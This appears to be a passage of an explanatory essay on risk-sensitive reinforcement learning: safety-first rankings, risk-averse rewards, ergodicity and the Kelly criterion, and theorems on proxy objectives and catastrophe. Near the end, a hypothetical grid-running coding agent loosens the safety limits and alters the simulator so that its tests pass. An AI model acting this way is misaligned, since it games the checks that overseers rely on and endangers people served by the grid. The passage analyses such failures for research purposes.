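Suppose a car crashes on ten in ten million trips if it takes the 136-step detour, and on nine if it takes a 10,000-step detour. A safety-first car takes the longer route, or never leaves if staying parked carries no risk. The longer route gives up 9,864 points per trip to prevent one crash in ten million trips, or about 99 billion points per crash prevented.

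An agent that estimates risks from data will seldom find two estimates exactly equal, so the car almost never compares travel times. One extra crash in the records of one route could make the car avoid that route permanently.

In 2015, Kyle Wray and colleagues proposed softening the ranking by allowing some slack in each objective. The car could treat every policy within one in a million of the lowest achievable risk as equally safe, and then take the fastest. This works like a crash budget that starts from the lowest achievable risk instead of zero, so some policy always meets it. But it also lets the car trade safety for speed again, which the strict ranking was meant to forbid. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves say that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

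### Risk aversion and memory

Skalse and Abate also ask whether a designer can build risk aversion into the reward. Let G₁ be the return under the original reward. The designer wants a new reward whose return, G₂, is a curved function of G₁, such as its logarithm, so that maximising the mean of G₂ produces cautious behaviour. Both rewards must be Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action.

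The theorem says that this is impossible. If γ is at least 0.5, and the two returns put all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b > 0

The new return is the old one on a different scale, so an agent that maximises its mean behaves as before. This rules out logarithmic, power, quadratic and exponential utilities.

Under a curved utility, whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the agent already has. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty on variance. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total reward with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it first received gives a total of 1 every time. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember its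 first reward.

The theorem is limited because it covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, the state already records the past and a suitable reward can exist. Skalse and Abate answer that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write this reward, which would not work in other environments.

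The theorem also assumes one discount factor for every step. With undiscounted returns, exponential utility escapes the theorem if the factor can vary. For a step with reward r followed by a return of G,

1 − e^(−θ(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−θr)) + e^(−θr) × (1 − e^(−θG))

The right-hand side is an ordinary reward plus the discounted utility of what follows, with e^(−θr) as the discount factor. For a step that loses a point, this factor is slightly above 1. Bowling and colleagues prove a version of their result that allows such factors.

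A more general approach is to add the past reward to the state, as Bäuerle and Ott's running balance does for CVaR. Later work extended their method to general utility functions in 2014 and to wider families of risk measures in 2021 (*Decoupling Time and Risk*, 2026). *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that policies that depend only on this augmented state are again optimal for many objectives defined on the whole return distribution. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the reward so far for any objective that is a weighted average of the return's quantiles.

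Changing the reward fully solves the problem when the goal is to maximise the expected value of a utility function u of the final return. At each step, the designer gives the agent a reward of u(new total) − u(old total), and these rewards add up to the final utility minus a constant.

Adding past reward only partly fixes the problem for variance and CVaR, because they also break independence. For example, if the goal is the mean minus 0.01 times the variance, a guaranteed 209 points beats a guaranteed 164. But if each prize is instead won or lost on a coin toss, the larger scores −4.7 and the smaller 14.8, so the smaller prize wins. The agent can still find the best policy for one environment, for instance by searching over target returns, but no single reward reproduces the whole ranking. Adding past reward does not help at all with a safety-first goal, which breaks continuity however much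 the agent remembers.

### The average player and the typical player

An expected value averages over imagined copies of the agent, and it can grow while almost every copy is ruined. For example, in a coin game from the work of Ole Peters, a player starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails.

After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 points. Their mean is 110.25, which is growth of 5 per cent per toss, yet three players in four have lost points. One head and one tail multiply a player's points by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent of their points per toss. After 100 tosses, the mean is about 13,150 points, but the typical player has about half a point and only 14 per cent of players are ahead. After 1,000 tosses, about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

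A reward process is ergodic if the average reward across many agents at one moment equals the average that one agent receives over a very long run. In the coin game these differ. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, let an agent choose what fraction x of its points to stake. The mean grows by 5x per cent per toss, so maximising it means staking everything. The growth of one player over a long run depends on the average logarithm instead:

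growth per toss = ½ × ln[(1 + 0.5x)(1 − 0.4x)]

A typical player's gain per toss is highest at x = 0.25, where it is about 0.6 per cent. Gamblers and investors call the rule for finding such stakes the Kelly criterion.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to a catastrophic failure. A robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, where someone permanently destroys the robot on 1 per cent of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

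The two examples call for different remedies. On the direct route, the robot averages 99 deliveries and about 8,900 points in its lifetime. If it will make 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total. Maximising expected return over the robot's working life, instead of over one trip, therefore corrects the mistake. Using a longer period does not help in the coin game, because staking everything has the highest expected return over any number of tosses.

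The same distinction applies to average-reward methods, which maximise the long-run expected reward per step. Baumann and colleagues point out that these methods would still stake everything in the coin game. However, they would send the delivery robot along the safe route, because its long-run average is 4 points per step and the direct route's is zero.

### Training on transformed returns

The remedy for the coin game is an ergodicity transformation, a function h of the accumulated return whose changes behave the same way at every level of return. The mean change in h across many agents then matches its average change in one long run. In this game, h is the logarithm. When the player stakes everything, each toss adds 0.405 to h or subtracts 0.511 from it, whether the player has 10 points or 10,000. The average change is negative, so an agent that maximises the average change in h learns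 to stake less.

The 2023 method of Baumann and colleagues learns h when nobody knows the rules:

1. Record how the return changes over a run.
2. Fit a curve that gives the typical squared change at each level of return.
3. Divide 1 by the square root of that curve, and add up the result from low returns to high ones to get h.
4. Train the agent on the changes in h.

In the coin game, the typical change is proportional to the current return R. Step 3 therefore adds up 1/R, which gives the logarithm. The researchers trained PPO on three kinds of reward and ran each finished policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses:

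| Reward during training | Median final points | Mean final points |
|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in the learned h | about 17,500 | about 957,000 |

Over a million runs, the ordinary policy's mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included a few extremely lucky players. The transformed rewards clearly helped the typical player, though neither agent was optimal. Always staking a quarter would give a median of about 50,000. The logarithm agent's results are consistent with staking about a tenth, and in some training runs agents learned to stake nothing.

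The same paper tested the learned transformation on two simulated machines after changing their dimensions. The transformation slightly improved balance when the pole on a cart was made longer. It also allowed a robot arm with a longer link to reach its target, while the ordinary agent ended close to the minimum reward. Each comparison used five runs. These tests measure how well a policy performs on altered machinery, so they are only indirect evidence about catastrophic failure.

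*Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) avoids learning h. Its method weights the expected return by 1 − λ and an estimate of long-run growth by λ. The estimate is the Nth root of |S|, multiplied by the sign of S, where S is the sum of rewards in a window of N steps. At λ = 1, the method also learned a winning stake in the coin game, and it did better than ordinary multi-step Q-learning in cart-pole and Lunar Lander.

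However, it is doubtful protection against catastrophe. The theory assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible failure. The root also shrinks large losses as well as large gains. With N = 10, a window that loses 90 points scores −1.6 and one that loses 9,000 scores only −2.5.

A further method leaves the reward unchanged but makes the agent face the same choice repeatedly within an episode, carrying its points forward. In each choice, the agent can keep its points or take the coin gamble, with the chance of losing varied. Gambling gives a better mean result from one toss when the chance of losing is below 56 per cent, but better long-run growth only when it is below 44 per cent. Baumann and colleagues report that repeating the choice moved the point at which the agent stopped gambling from around 56 per cent towards 44 per cent. They add that researchers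 have tried all three methods only in fairly simple environments.

### Whether utility theory already covers this

Maximising the expected logarithm of final points gives the same stake of 25 per cent. This is ordinary expected utility maximisation with the logarithm as the utility function, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed a theory of this kind in 1738. The coin game is therefore an argument against maximising expected points when points compound and the player cares about the typical result, but not against maximising expected utility.

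Baumann and colleagues reply that utility theory explains risk aversion by psychology, which machines do not have, while the ergodicity approach derives the transformation from how rewards grow. That derivation helps a designer choose a utility. In the coin game, agents trained with a risk-averse exponential transformation learned to stake nothing, because the shape of that transformation does not suit compounding rewards.

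What the owner should want depends on whether the risk can be spread, not only on how rewards grow. If 10,000 players pool their points after every toss and share them equally, the pool grows by between 4 and 6 per cent on nearly every toss, and staking everything is sensible. The owner of one agent cannot spread the risk like this. A fleet owner who replaces wrecked cars is in much the same position as the pool, and can reasonably maximise the mean reward.

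The logarithm is also minus infinity at zero, so an agent that maximises its expected value would refuse any chance of losing everything, however small. This is the safety-first rule again, and it has the same difficulties.

### When the objective itself is wrong

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent whose reward is a proxy that only approximates what its designer wants. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

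Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the goal. A humanoid robot with random settings, for example, falls over and lies there. The second is a highly capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal, which may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the second does far worse. A result is catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V, set between the values of the two baselines.

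The proof counts how much information about the designer's wishes the proxy must contain to stay above that threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / A

A is the attainability, the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures the distance between the threshold and the value v from pursuing an unrelated goal (with a small allowance for its variability):

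D = V log₂(V / v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − v))

Intuitively, describing one good outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it. The designer has to describe enough alternatives to include one the agent can reach. If the proxy contains too little information, an agent that maximises it perfectly must fall below the threshold.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions, that the designer's wishes are statistically independent of which outcomes are attainable and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Another theorem relaxes the second assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same value, so the agent can generalise only within a group.

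How alarming the bound is depends on V, v and the attainability. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is not an impossible amount of data. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. For D alone to reach a terabyte at V = 0.5, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

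Grouping outcomes could also shrink the requirement. If one group covered every outcome in which the agent switches itself off and nothing else changes, a capable agent could probably reach it in almost any environment. A would then be close to 1, and the bound would be only a few bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups will be about as hard to attain as single outcomes, but their argument assumes that outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. The theorem establishes that catastrophe follows from its conditions, but whether real objectives meet those conditions is still open.

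One example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid. Its reward depends on having few power cuts and on its code passing simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of power cuts, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is then at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent making random changes would probably never get one accepted.

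This differs from the car's gamble on the shortcut. If the penalty for a wreck is correct, the owner should approve of the gamble, and a car that learned to steer better would crash less. If the owner entered a penalty of 40 when it should have been 10,000, correcting that one number fixes the problem.

Suppose a third road runs through a neighbour's garden, takes 91 steps and never causes a crash, and the owner forgot to include the garden in the reward. Every trip returns 209, so the mean, the worst case and the CVaR at any α are all 209, and the garden road ranks first on each measure. It also ranks first under a safety-first rule, unless the owner has listed the garden as unsafe. Avoiding low returns does not prevent harm that comes with a high return, and a more capable car will find more roads like this one.

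Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent's capability can help. They penalise the agent for moving away from the harmless uninformed policies. Some proxy and some strength of penalty then give a better result than those policies, however little information the designer can supply, as long as the policies are not all equally good. The theorem does not specify the right proxy or strength. It also does not show what happens if the designer keeps correcting the reward while the agent works, because the catastrophe results cover only objectives fixed in advance.
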